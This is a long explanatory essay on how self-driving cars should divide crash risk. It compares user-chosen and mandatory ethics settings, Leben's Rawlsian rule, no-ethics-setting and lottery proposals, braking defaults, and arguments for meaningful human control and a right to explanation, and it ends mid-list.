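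The case for a common rule is stronger if it does not depend on such crashes. Himmelreich (2020), in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, gives the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic. The risk in one turn is negligible, but whoever designs the behaviour of a large fleet decides how it makes all of its turns at once. If each turn had a one in 100 million chance of injuring somebody and the fleet made two billion turns a year, that decision would account for about 20 injuries a year.

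On this view, cars make small trade-offs between their users' risk and other people's on every trip. The case for one setting then depends on whether self-protective driving adds more to other people's risk than it takes off the user's own. In simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, counting everyone's risk generally cut other people's risk by a larger percentage than it raised the car's own. This suggests that self-protective driving does add more risk than it removes, but the percentages start from different levels of risk, so they don't show which change is larger in absolute terms.

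Gogoll and Müller's argument also assumes that users care mainly about themselves. When Johanna sets her car to protect her, Karl loses three times as much safety as she gains, so she would leave it on the common setting if she cared about his safety more than a third as much as her own. Krügel found in a representative German survey that participants were willing to take risks to benefit other road users, and suggested that the dilemma may be milder when the choice is about risks. If most users are like that, a common rule would need to restrain fewer people, and fewer would resent it.

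### Least total harm, or the best deal for the worst-off

Any common rule that left Johanna and Karl below 6 would be better for both of them than universal self-protection, so the prisoner's dilemma does not determine which rule to choose. Gogoll and Müller wanted to minimise harm, but they left open whether a person's age should affect how much their life counts. They also left open whether the rule should count pedestrians, who have no setting of their own, or only people in vehicles.

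The main alternative is the Rawlsian rule of protecting whoever would be worst off, which the philosopher Derek Leben proposed for AVs in 2017. It comes from Rawls's idea that fair rules are the ones people would agree to from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which position in society they would occupy. Rawls thought that people choosing in this way would make the worst position as good as possible. Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) explains how a car would apply the rule:

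1. It estimates each person's chance of survival on each path.
2. It finds the lowest of these chances for each path.
3. It takes the path whose lowest chance is highest.
4. If two paths tie, it sets the tied figures aside and compares the next lowest. If nothing separates the paths, it picks one at random.

In the worked example, a car can brake in its lane and hit four pedestrians, each with a 5 per cent chance of surviving, or swerve into a wall, leaving its passenger a 1 per cent chance. Anyone the car does not endanger has a 99 per cent chance. Under Leben's rule the car hits the pedestrians, because their 5 per cent chance is better than the passenger's 1 per cent. On average, that kills about 3.8 people instead of 1. If the two chances were swapped, the car would swerve, although the expected deaths on each path would barely change. To apply the rule properly, a planner would have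 to estimate people's chances of survival to within a few percentage points in a fraction of a second.

Contissa and colleagues used the veil of ignorance to argue against Leben's rule. In their case, a car can stay on course and expose one pedestrian to a 0.9 risk of death, or swerve and expose three passers-by to a 0.6 risk each. Leben's rule requires it to swerve, which gives somebody who might be any of the four a 1.8/4 = 0.45 chance of dying (misprinted as 0.5 in the paper). That is twice the chance if the car stays on course, so a rational person behind the veil would want it to stay. Contissa and colleagues thought the rule went wrong by treating a risk of death as the harm itself, when somebody who dies after running a 0.6 risk is no better off than somebody who dies after running a 0.9 risk.

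Contissa and colleagues found the rule easier to accept for injuries that are certain but differ in severity. Suppose one pedestrian will lose the use of both legs (a harm of 0.6) if the car stays on course, while three passers-by will each lose the use of one leg (a harm of 0.3 each) if it swerves. Someone might want the car to swerve for the sake of equality, though Contissa and colleagues called even this very debatable.

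| Case | Total harm, stay / swerve | Harm to worst-off, stay / swerve | Least total harm | Leben's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian at 0.9, or three passers-by at 0.6 each | 0.9 / 1.8 | 0.9 / 0.6 | Stays | Swerves |
| One person loses the use of both legs, or three lose the use of one | 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.6 / 0.3 | Stays | Swerves |
| Four pedestrians at 0.95 each, or one passenger at 0.99 | 3.81 / 1.03 | 0.95 / 0.99 | Swerves | Stays |

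Leben replies, as Philosophical Disquisitions reports it, that any moral rule gives strange results in some cases if a machine follows it consistently. Another objection is that his rule rewards people for being fragile, since it favours whoever is least likely to survive. Leben answers that precautions protect people in every other kind of crash, so few people would give them up to gain this advantage. Minimising total harm has a similar fault, because it can steer a car towards the motorcyclist wearing a helmet in Goodall's example.

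For risks of death, minimising total harm seems the better rule. It also fits the reason for having a common rule. Johanna accepts the law because it lowers her own chance of dying, and Leben's rule could raise that chance. This reason gives weaker support to minimising total harm for people who are not equally likely to be in every position. Someone who cycles to work every day is the more vulnerable party in most encounters with cars, and could reasonably want a rule that gives extra weight to whoever is worst off.

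### Who created the danger

Both rules ignore how the danger arose. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, argues that this is a mistake. In one example, three students racing home from a party jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver can hit them or steer onto the footpath and hit a man walking back to work. Minimising deaths means hitting the man. Kauppinen thinks this would be wrong, because the students took a gamble and the man did not. But if a misleading sign had sent three marathon runners onto a road open to traffic, Kauppinen thinks the driver should spare them and hit the pedestrian, because the runners could not have known of the danger.

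According to Kauppinen, people become liable to bear a harm if they voluntarily did something that created the danger, were in a position to know that it might, and could have done something else without an unreasonable burden. Liability here means only that they have lost their right not to be harmed in that way, not that they are to blame.

An AV cannot apply this test to pedestrians, because it would have to judge what they knew and intended. Kauppinen accepts this and suggests that human drivers might have to take over where the risk of hitting people is high. That would rule out driverless taxis on many city streets.

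Designers can apply the test to the car's own user without knowing anyone's state of mind. Kauppinen imagines Jerry, who keeps his AV in good order. A freak event sends it off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, and it can either hit her or plunge into a ravine with Jerry inside. Jerry chose to travel in a heavy, fast machine, knowing that such machines sometimes endanger people. Janey did nothing that creates a significant risk. Designers should therefore make the user bear the larger share of an unavoidable risk by default. Jerry was careful, so his responsibility is slight, and Kauppinen suggests that the car might therefore use a lottery with a 4/5 chance of endangering him and a 1/5 chance of endangering her.

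The philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin argued that a user whose AV crashes has done only what other users do and is merely unlucky. Kauppinen replies that bad luck spares a user like Jerry from blame, but somebody has to bear the harm from his trip, and it is fairer that he does.

This reasoning also counts against an egoistic setting on the knob. Kauppinen allows that a human driver may be entitled to stay on course to save their own life, because morality might otherwise demand too much. Setting a car in advance to hit an innocent person is harder to excuse, because a user who chooses otherwise accepts only a minute chance of dying in a rare accident.

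The argument is stronger for Jerry, who owns his car, than for a robotaxi passenger. The passenger asked for the ride, but the company put the car on the road and profits from it, and may have no staff on board to share the danger. A child in the back seat did not choose to travel. A passenger who cannot drive or walk far may have had no reasonable alternative, in which case Kauppinen's conditions would release them. These differences would make it hard to justify a common rule that always puts passengers second, though they would not justify one that favours passengers either.

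### Whether a common rule takes away the user's choice

Under any of these rules, the law decides in advance that some people will die in cars they would have set differently. Defenders of personal settings think that neither a government nor a manufacturer has the moral authority to decide this. The objection becomes more serious once people depend on AVs. Brändle and Schmidt imagine a Kantian who cannot accept the utilitarian values that every AV in their country follows. As AVs replace other transport, the Kantian has to ride in a car they consider immoral or go without transport.

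Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez, in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, reply that the objection mistakes a political question for a personal one. A driver in an emergency asks "what should I do?", but a legislature that regulates thousands of cars asks "what shall we do?". Legislatures already impose speed limits, priority at junctions and seat belts without first settling which moral theory is true. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues think legislatures may require AVs to put pedestrians' safety first in most circumstances. This would not favour one part of society, because anyone can walk one day and ride the next. They resist letting buyers choose, or pay extra for, a more or less altruistic car.

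The comparison with speed limits is imperfect, because a speed limit restricts the danger that drivers create, whereas a crash rule may direct danger at the person who obeys it. People also differ in how much they walk and how much they ride in cars. The reply supports the legislature's right to choose more than it supports any particular choice. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues admit that a community that valued individual freedom above all else could choose differently, and such a community might well vote for personal settings.

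Brändle and Schmidt consider a rule legitimate if the state can justify it from commitments that all reasonable citizens share, whatever their religion or philosophy. A majority vote alone is not enough. The shared commitments might include a right to mobility and the principle that nobody may impose a serious health risk on another person. These two conflict on any road, so people have to adjust them until they fit together as plausibly as possible. Citizens under a rule justified this way keep their political autonomy, because they would accept the rule if they thought it through.

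This would satisfy the Kantian only if people share enough commitments to produce a rule. If they do not, Brändle and Schmidt suggest that AVs could follow roughly the same rules as human drivers, or that society might keep AVs off the road. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, argue that public preferences, such as those recorded in a poll, should inform the discussion without deciding it, since majorities have often held views that people later recognised as prejudice. They do not want to leave the decision to moral philosophers either, because philosophers disagree and have their own biases.

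Even an imperfect public decision has one advantage over a personal setting, because pedestrians can vote for the people who write the law but have no say in how a stranger sets a car.

### A common default with some room to change it

A common rule can still leave users some choice. Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*, proposes a hybrid in which the law mandates the default settings and users have limited control over them. Formosa draws on work about choice architecture, or how the presentation of options affects what people choose. Defaults have a strong effect because many people never change them. A robotaxi passenger who ignored the menu would get the legal default instead of a setting that suited the company.

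Under this hybrid, users could depart from the default within limits, and Kauppinen's argument suggests one way to set those limits. Users could choose settings that risk only minor harm to people, such as how sharply the car may brake to avoid denting a parked van when braking might bruise the occupants. They might also volunteer to bear more of a serious risk themselves, though a parent could hardly volunteer a child in the next seat. They could not protect themselves by endangering an innocent person's life. Johanna could accept a risk above 4 for Karl's sake, but she could not lower hers to 3 by raising his to 7.

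## The case for no ethics setting, or for leaving the choice to chance

Some writers think that neither the user nor the state should rank lives, because ranking them is wrong. In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, the philosopher Tomislav Bracanović proposes automated vehicles with no ethics setting, meaning that their software has no rule for choosing one human life over another. Others would have the car choose at random.

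### Bracanović's case against both kinds of setting

Bracanović expects most personal settings to be selfish, and objects that a selfish setting uses other people merely as means, a phrase from Immanuel Kant. A customer and a pizza delivery driver also use each other as means, one to get a pizza and the other to earn a wage, but both agree to it. By contrast, nobody has agreed to be run over by a stranger's AV so that it can avoid hitting the back of a truck.

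Bracanović thinks a mandatory setting that minimises deaths has the same fault, since the state would be sacrificing people who never consented. The setting would also replace the person's own judgement with the state's when lives are at stake. A referendum would not help, because a majority can be wrong about a moral question.

Utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, might still welcome a rule that saves the most lives. Bracanović answers them with a well-known hospital case. Five dying patients each need a different organ, and a healthy person who came in for routine tests could supply all five. Most utilitarians would forbid the killing, partly because people who knew that doctors did this would be afraid of hospitals. An AV that minimised deaths would likewise kill people because they happened to be outnumbered, and the fear would spread more widely because almost everyone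 uses streets. Bracanović thinks people would be even more frightened if the software also considered age or health, or if officials could not explain how it worked.

Bracanović concedes that a mandatory ethics setting would save the most lives, and ranks having no ethics setting second, ahead of selfish settings. In one illustration, automated vehicles without ethics settings eliminate 80 per cent of road deaths, and adding ethics settings eliminates the other 20 per cent. Bracanović would give up even that additional 20 per cent, just as many people reject torturing kidnappers although it might sometimes save a life.

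The objection about using people as means applies to some crashes better than others. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, discusses a case in which an empty car's brakes fail in front of five pedestrians, and the only way to stop it is to steer a small AV with one passenger into its path. That plan uses the passenger's car as a barrier. But when a car swerves onto a pavement to save its passenger, hitting the person standing there doesn't help the passenger, who would be just as safe if the pavement were empty. Hitting that person may still be wrong, but the better reason is that they had no part in the danger.

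The argument from fear is weaker. For it to hold against a mandatory setting that saves the most lives, people would have to fear being sacrificed more than they fear dying. Bracanović accepts that this fear might be irrational and does not claim to have measured it. People also already die in traffic because they were in the wrong place, and this does not cause general terror.

Bracanović never says what a car without an ethics setting should do when it is about to hit somebody.

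### The German Ethics Commission on counting victims

Bracanović builds on the work of a German government commission that was chaired by a former constitutional judge and included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drew up 20 rules, one of which forbids offsetting victims against one another. The commission's main reason was that each individual is "sacrosanct", so nobody has a duty to die for others, even when nothing else would save them. It followed a 2006 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court rejected a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not treat innocent people as mere instruments for saving others.

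The commission also worried about who decides. In its example, a driver on a hillside road comes upon children playing and can either go over the cliff or risk killing them. A human driver either accepts the risk of death or does not. If a programmer has decided in advance, even correctly, somebody else has made the driver's choice for a general type of situation. A court can look back at what one driver did in an emergency and find it unlawful but excusable. The commission doubted that anyone could program such judgements in advance.

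In its rule against offsetting, the commission also wrote that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", because nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be. A rule that reduces everyone's risk equally is in the interest even of the people who later die because of it. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

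This comes close to Gogoll and Müller's argument for a mandatory setting. It also means the ban on offsetting would forbid little, because a car that follows a general rule for reducing injuries will sooner or later hit one person instead of three. The condition that everyone's risk must fall equally may matter more, because few rules would meet it. A rule that saves the larger number, for example, lowers the risk more for people who travel in groups than for someone who usually travels alone.

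The members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and the only question is how many to save. They were firmer that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice bystanders. They also put people before property, although they noted that this could go wrong if the property were a road tanker full of oil or a city's power supply. The commission supports NES only in part, since it rejects some rankings and requires others.

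### Keep to the lane and brake

Engineers have often answered the question Bracanović leaves open by saying that the car should avoid such situations and brake if it can't. In 2016 Andrew Chatham, an engineer at Alphabet's X division, said that its cars had met nothing close to the trolley problem in millions of automated miles, according to Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016). The trolley problem is a thought experiment in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Daimler similarly said that neither programmers nor automated systems are "entitled to weigh the value of human lives", and that it concentrated on avoiding dilemmas altogether. *Self Driving Car Ethics* (2017), an Ethics Alarms blog post that quotes the company, objects that no program will avoid every accident.

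Hölzer, who works on driving ethics at Mercedes-Benz but wrote as a doctoral researcher, defends braking as the default in a crash. Swerving adds dangers that the car can't assess well. People in the next lane may react unpredictably, and the sensors may have missed some of them. Off the road, the car may lose grip, roll over or hit an obstacle. Hölzer adds that most dilemmas would probably begin with somebody breaking traffic law, and thinks it questionable to weigh the lives of people who obeyed the law against those of people who caused the danger. A UN regulation for Level 3 lane-keeping systems already allows a swerve only if it is at least as safe as braking and does not cause a collision or force another vehicle to brake harder than it can manage.

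Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how tyres grip and the car's limited information. A tyre has only so much grip, so a car that steers hard cannot also brake at full strength. Braking also makes a collision less severe when it cannot prevent one. A car that starts at 50 km/h and slows by 8 metres per second every second will still hit a person 10 metres ahead, but at about 21 km/h and with about a sixth of its original kinetic energy.

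Braking may not always be the best choice, because a car with a clear view of an empty lane beside it could sometimes avoid the person altogether by moving into that lane, and the UN regulation allows for that. But braking has a good deal in its favour as a default for cars that are unsure what surrounds them, and it is also what drivers behind and alongside are most likely to expect.

### A car without a rule still does something

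Hübner and White (2018), in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, make the main objection to having no ethics setting (NES), which is that a car in an unavoidable crash "will react in some way". If no programmer has written a rule for the situation, the overall design of the car's controls determines who gets hurt.

The pedestrian who steps out in front of an AV, from the earlier brake-or-swerve example, shows how much depends on that design. Swerving cut the pedestrian's expected harm from 0.08 to 0.01 but gave the passenger 0.06. Three designers could each leave out any rule about whose life matters more and still build cars that behave differently:

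| What the designer builds | Brake in lane | Swerve | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planner that adds up expected harm, with no weights | 0.08 | 0.07 | Swerves |
| A planner that makes a collision as unlikely as possible | 40% | 15% at most | Swerves |
| A car that always brakes in its lane | No comparison | No comparison | Brakes |

Leaving the weights out of a sum has the same effect as setting them all to one. The first designer has therefore chosen equal weights, and the car moves most of the danger to the passenger, as it would under a mandatory setting that minimised harm. The second planner gives a scratch and a death the same weight. According to *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, engineers tend to focus on the probability of a collision and ethicists on its severity.

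The third car in the table acts as if the passenger counted at least 1.17 times as much as the pedestrian, but it has no settled bias towards passengers. Suppose a van is following too closely. Hard braking would give the passenger an expected harm of 0.05 and a pedestrian ahead 0.01, while steering gently around the pedestrian would give the passenger 0.01 and the pedestrian 0.02. If the car still brakes, it acts as if the pedestrian counted at least four times as much as the passenger. No single pair of weights would produce both decisions. The braking rule favours different people depending on the layout of the road, so only crash records or simulations would show who fares worse overall.

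Engineers who make braking the rule have a partial defence. They can say that they chose it because it reduces the speed of impact and other road users can anticipate it, and that they never asked whose life was worth more. Bracanović could accept such a car. But once the engineers know from simulations how the rule distributes injuries, keeping it is also a decision about that distribution.

A braking rule also doesn't cover driving before an emergency. As Krügel argued, "hitting the brakes" does not settle how cars should distribute risk in regular traffic. Someone has to decide, for instance, how fast an AV passes a row of parked cars. The German commission wanted cars to pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users, which is already a rule about whose risk matters most.

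Hübner and White would keep harm minimisation for people who are involved in a crash and give extra protection to those who are not. They offer two ways to tell these groups apart:

- People are uninvolved if they would be unharmed had the car taken no action. This may forbid swerving into anyone in a neighbouring lane or on the pavement.
- People are uninvolved if they could reasonably expect to be safe and did not choose to take part in traffic, like customers in a roadside café. This protects the café but not necessarily the next lane.

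Hübner and White do not choose between these tests, which conflict in the brake-or-swerve example. The passenger comes to no harm unless the car swerves, so under the "no action" test the car must stay in its lane. Under the test of reasonable expectations, the passenger and a pedestrian who steps into the road have both entered traffic, so the car should minimise harm between them by swerving. The "no action" test is also hard to apply to a planner that chooses a new path at every time step, because such a car is always taking some action.

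### Drawing lots

A designer who accepts that every car will do something in a crash, but doesn't want to favour anybody, could let chance decide. Nagler and Helbing (2018) proposed, on grounds of fairness, that autonomous systems randomise such decisions and give everyone the same weight. They argued that favouring a select group would weaken the incentive to reduce risks for everyone. For example, passengers whose cars always protected them would have less reason to pay for safer streets.

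Bodenschatz (2025), in *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, gives a more practical reason for leaving the choice to chance. Many people approve of cars that save the greater number but do not want to buy one that is certain to sacrifice them whenever that would save more people. A car that chose at random would give them some protection without always putting them first. Bodenschatz compares self-sacrifice, self-preservation and a random choice between the two, and finds a moral argument for each in abstract thought experiments. Real driving conditions can strengthen or weaken each argument, so Bodenschatz wants all three options assessed before anyone programs a car for such dilemmas.

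Suppose a car must kill either its one passenger or three pedestrians. If it sacrifices the passenger with probability $q$, the expected number of deaths is

$$q \cdot 1 + (1-q) \cdot 3 = 3 - 2q$$

| Rule | Passenger's chance of dying | Each pedestrian's chance of dying | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most people | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Draw one of the four people and save that person's side | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1.5 |
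| Toss a fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Protect the passenger | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The coin gives all four people the same chance of survival, and nobody is certain to die because of the side they are on. But on average one more person dies than if the car saves the most people. With ten pedestrians, the average would be 4.5 more deaths. The odds stay the same however many pedestrians there are, so the second and third could complain that their presence made no difference. Drawing one of the four people avoids that complaint, and averages half a death more than saving the most people. Nagler and Helbing's principle of equal weight could support either lottery.

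Tossing a coin is hard to defend before anyone knows who will be where. Someone equally likely to be any of the four people has a one in four chance of dying if the car saves the most people and a one in two chance if it tosses a coin. The coin toss appeals mainly to people who expect to be the passenger, but it could still be justified if it persuaded them to use AVs, which are safer. If AVs prevented 100 deaths for every dilemma of this kind, tossing a coin would reduce that benefit to 99, and a rise of just over 1 per cent in the use of AVs would offset the loss. The figure of 100 is invented, and whether a lottery would attract anyone depends on attitudes such as those that *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) examined.

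Bracanović doubts that chance makes a sacrifice fair, and cites the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery". In this thought experiment, a computer picks a healthy person at random whenever that person's organs could save two or more patients. Doctors would not choose the victim, but people would still live in terror of the draw. Bracanović adds that picking the victim from the whole population seems no fairer than picking one from the patients already in hospital.

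The comparison works against some car lotteries but not others. Harris's computer picks someone who was in no danger. If a car is bound to hit one of two people in its path, drawing lots between them puts nobody new in danger. But if it could either hit a pedestrian in the road or swerve into someone on the pavement, even a fair coin toss would give the person on the pavement a one in two chance of dying in a crash that would otherwise have missed them.

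### When a lottery has a reason behind it

If a car tosses a coin to decide whether to spare its passenger or the pedestrians, nothing about the people involved explains who dies. But the decision to toss the coin can have a reason, which is that the people in danger have equally good claims to be spared and any other way of choosing would favour one of them without grounds. A manufacturer could publish that reason and the odds in advance. The victim's family would then know why the choice was left to chance, although there would still be no reason why the car spared somebody else.

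A car that breaks ties by the order in which its software lists the options uses a procedure that nobody chose for its fairness. That order might always go against people on the same side of the road.

The justification for a fair coin fails when the claims are unequal. Anyone who thinks numbers matter will see a relevant difference between three lives and one, and it is also relevant if one person caused the danger. A coin toss that ignores such differences is arbitrary in its design as well as its result. Kauppinen's lottery, which gave the AV's user a four in five chance of bearing the danger, avoids this by adjusting the odds to each person's responsibility. A fair draw is easiest to defend as a tiebreaker, which is its role in Leben's rule.

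Exact ties will be rare in a planner that calculates to several decimal places, so somebody must decide how close two paths have to be to count as tied. In the brake-or-swerve example, a modest error in one estimate would change which path ranks as less harmful. When the software can't tell which one is, braking seems better than drawing lots. Drawing lots would be fair, but braking slows the car and is easier for others to anticipate.

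The car would also have to make its random choice only once. A planner that tossed a fair coin at every time step would have a 1 in 512 chance of getting the same result ten times in a row, so it would almost certainly change course partway through. The car would have to keep to its first choice as its estimates changed, but abandon it if the pedestrian jumped clear.

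## Whether a car owes reasons or only a good safety record

A person injured by an AV may want to know why it did what it did, whoever set the rule for its crash decisions. Some philosophers, and a group of experts who advised the European Commission, think this person should get an answer however safe the fleet is. They hold that a machine that can kill people must act on reasons humans recognise, and that some human must be able to explain and defend what it did. Others think people on the road need cars that rarely hurt anyone, and that explanations matter only if they make the cars safer.

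### Meaningful human control

The most precise version of the demand for reasons came from a debate about weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of lethal force, but they had no detailed theory of what this required. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, and suggested that cars should meet them too.

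Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would behave differently if either were different. Good results are not enough to show that a system does this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that was trained to tell wolves from huskies and made no mistakes on new pictures. It relied on snow in the background, because most of the wolf pictures had some, and would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

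A car can fail in a similar way. In 2018 an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and that its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The car's builders surely wanted it to stop for anyone in the road, but its software used a narrower criterion.

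Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Suppose a driverless taxi hits a pedestrian at dusk. The engineers knew its software often misjudged how fast people were walking in poor light, but they assumed the operations team would keep the cars off dark streets. The operations manager accepted responsibility for where the cars went but had never heard of the weakness. Each meets one of the tests, but nobody meets both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

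In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) argues that Uber could not close the gap in responsibility after its crash by naming someone, such as the test driver or a software engineer, as the responsible person. Whoever is to answer for a car needs training for that role and a practical way to carry it out before a crash happens.

### Control without a user setting

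The passenger does not have to choose an ethics setting, because the reasons that a car tracks can be those of its designers or of the legislators who regulate it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would have cars follow the traffic rules set by public authorities, and sometimes the unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes this kind of control as depending more on how well a system's behaviour matches people's reasons than on a causal link such as a hand on the wheel.

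The user's wishes still carry some weight. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) applied tracking to cars that a person can also drive. In its example, as Kozlovski retells it, Lucy takes manual control of her car on the way home and then fails to slow down for an obstruction, so the car takes control back. It acts on an immediate wish, such as wanting to drive, only when that wish does not conflict with a more general reason, such as safety. Similarly, a robotaxi could hurry for a rider who is late for a train, but only as far as safety and the law allow.

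An ethical knob might even weaken control in this sense. The car would respond to the rider's reasons, but a rider who did not know how the setting affected a pedestrian's risk could not satisfy tracing. A remote agent may not satisfy it either. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists the usual problems for human operators of automated systems: they have too little information and time, and they tend to accept what the machine proposes. The agent in Michigan who told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals influenced what happened, but not enough to put the car under meaningful human control.

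The theory still applies to designers who leave a crash decision to chance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the outcome.

Another way to keep control is to change the road. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control on a road that separates it from them. Renda (2018), in *Ethics, algorithms and self-driving cars*, proposed more generally that policymakers should prefer arrangements in which no machine has to make decisions about human lives, even if other arrangements look more efficient.

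Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad goals. A manufacturer might meet both conditions for such control if it knowingly gave its passengers' safety double weight, understood what this did to pedestrians and was ready to take the blame. That would depend on whose reasons count as relevant, which supporters of personal and mandatory settings already disagree about.

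### A duty to explain

The EU's 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI include a principle of explicability. *Operationalising the Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Fossa, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2022) reports that, under the guidelines, automated decisions should be explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect directly or indirectly. Explanations should be timely and suited to the recipient's knowledge. The more harm an error could do, the harder designers should work to make the system less opaque.

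In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Černý and colleagues (2020) applied these ideas to cars in 20 recommendations to the European Commission. In one, they asked manufacturers and operators to make sure people can obtain "factual, intelligible explanations" of how a car decides, particularly after something has gone wrong. They argued that without an explanation, people cannot contest a decision that harms them, and nobody can tell who is responsible for a failure.

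Another recommendation defines accountability as a duty to explain what happened and one's part in it. Bonnefon and colleagues described a car with a driver, a manufacturer, a supplier of digital systems and perhaps another firm that did the machine learning. Other drivers supply some of its data, and public agencies set the standards, regulate the traffic and license the drivers. After a crash, it may be unclear whether any of them can explain what the car did.

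Bonnefon and colleagues wanted the relevant people to be able to understand each of a car's actions through the choices of at least one person who designed, controlled or used the system. They did not require a human to have caused every action, and the person identified would not automatically be to blame or have to pay compensation. Separating explanation from blame and liability makes the duty easier to accept, since engineers who expect punishment have reason to say as little as possible. Bonnefon and colleagues also warned against scapegoating, such as blaming a user who gets the controls back a split second before a crash, or a developer for an employer's decision.

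This is very close to tracing, and the overlap is not a coincidence. Santoni de Sio was the rapporteur of the 14-member group, according to *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles* (Santoni de Sio, 2021).

The group also wanted a good safety record. Its first recommendation is that AVs reduce physical harm and that this be shown publicly against an objective baseline. It thought that regulating a car's exact behaviour in an unavoidable crash might be impossible. Such behaviour could still be ethical if it resulted from how the car distributed risk in all its driving, with the aim of making roads safer and kinds of road user more equal. Explaining one crash would then often require explaining that general policy.

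Fossa and colleagues, a group of philosophers and engineers in Milan, complained that the recommendations give little guidance on which of a car's functions need explaining. People can get a driving licence without studying mechanical engineering, and passengers don't need to know how a car combines its internal sensor readings. Fossa and colleagues suggested starting from the risk of harm. By that test, a rule for dividing danger between people should be among the first things explained. They also thought a car might be unable to justify a decision to its users when time is short, so an explanation of a crash decision will normally have to come afterwards.

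### Why an injured person might have a claim to an answer

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2020) argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* that responsibility involves two parties, one who acts and one who bears the consequences. On his account, being responsible partly means being answerable to the person affected, who may ask for reasons and deserves a reply. A machine cannot reply as a responsible agent, so the people who build and use it must be able to. If they don't understand the system well enough to give reasons, they fall short of their responsibility even when it works well.

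Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, started from the interest in "informed self-advocacy" of people who live under the decisions of institutions such as employers and lenders. They need the rules explained beforehand so that they can plan. Afterwards, they need an explanation of how the institution applied the rules so that they can point out mistakes and unfair treatment.

The argument about lenders also applies fairly well to the weights in a car's planner. Cyclists who knew that a company's cars put passengers first could campaign against the company's permit or choose other streets. After a crash, a family that knew the rule could argue that it was unjust or that the car had misapplied it. The argument is weaker for a freak event that nobody could have planned around and that will never recur. Coeckelbergh's argument covers that case too, because it does not depend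 on the explanation being useful.

An adequate explanation of a crash decision has to say why the car did one thing rather than another. Kozlovski imagines a meal planner that recommends a banana "because of the creaminess". This explains what is good about the banana, but not why the planner didn't recommend a sweet pear instead. A company could likewise truthfully say that its car braked because braking makes an impact less severe, but the pedestrian's family would still not know why the car didn't swerve. To explain that, the company would have to say, for instance, that its software gave the passenger's risk double weight, or that it wrongly classified the next lane as occupied.

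### What eighteen experts wanted a car to consider

If a car must respond to human reasons, somebody has to specify which ones. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) at Delft University of Technology put this question to experts on AVs. They contacted 35 and interviewed 18 of them online. Twelve of those interviewed worked in universities and six in industry, and all but one were in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. Their fields included motion planning, ethics, law and traffic psychology.

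The interviewers first asked what an AV should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and which moral aspects mattered. Suryana and colleagues sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons. Those concerning other people included safety, fairness, obeying traffic law and behaving in ways that others find courteous and predictable. Others concerned the passenger's comfort, the length of the trip and the handover of control to a human driver. One expert said that a car required to avoid all risk might never move.

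The experts then watched a video of an AV taking a commuter to an important meeting. The AV comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty, and no safe place to pass is in sight. The interviewers asked what would happen next and why.

Experts who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Those who expected it to overtake gave a wider range of reasons, and several of them assumed that the human driver would lose patience and take over. Some experts also volunteered a view about what the car should do. Only one, the sole expert with a background in AV law, said explicitly that it should stay behind. Several others wanted it to overtake despite the lines, because they thought following slowly could unsettle the cyclist, frustrate the people behind and create new dangers.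 Experts therefore cited safety as a reason both to follow the cyclist and to pass.

From these answers Suryana and colleagues drew three guidelines:

- An AV must always put safety first.
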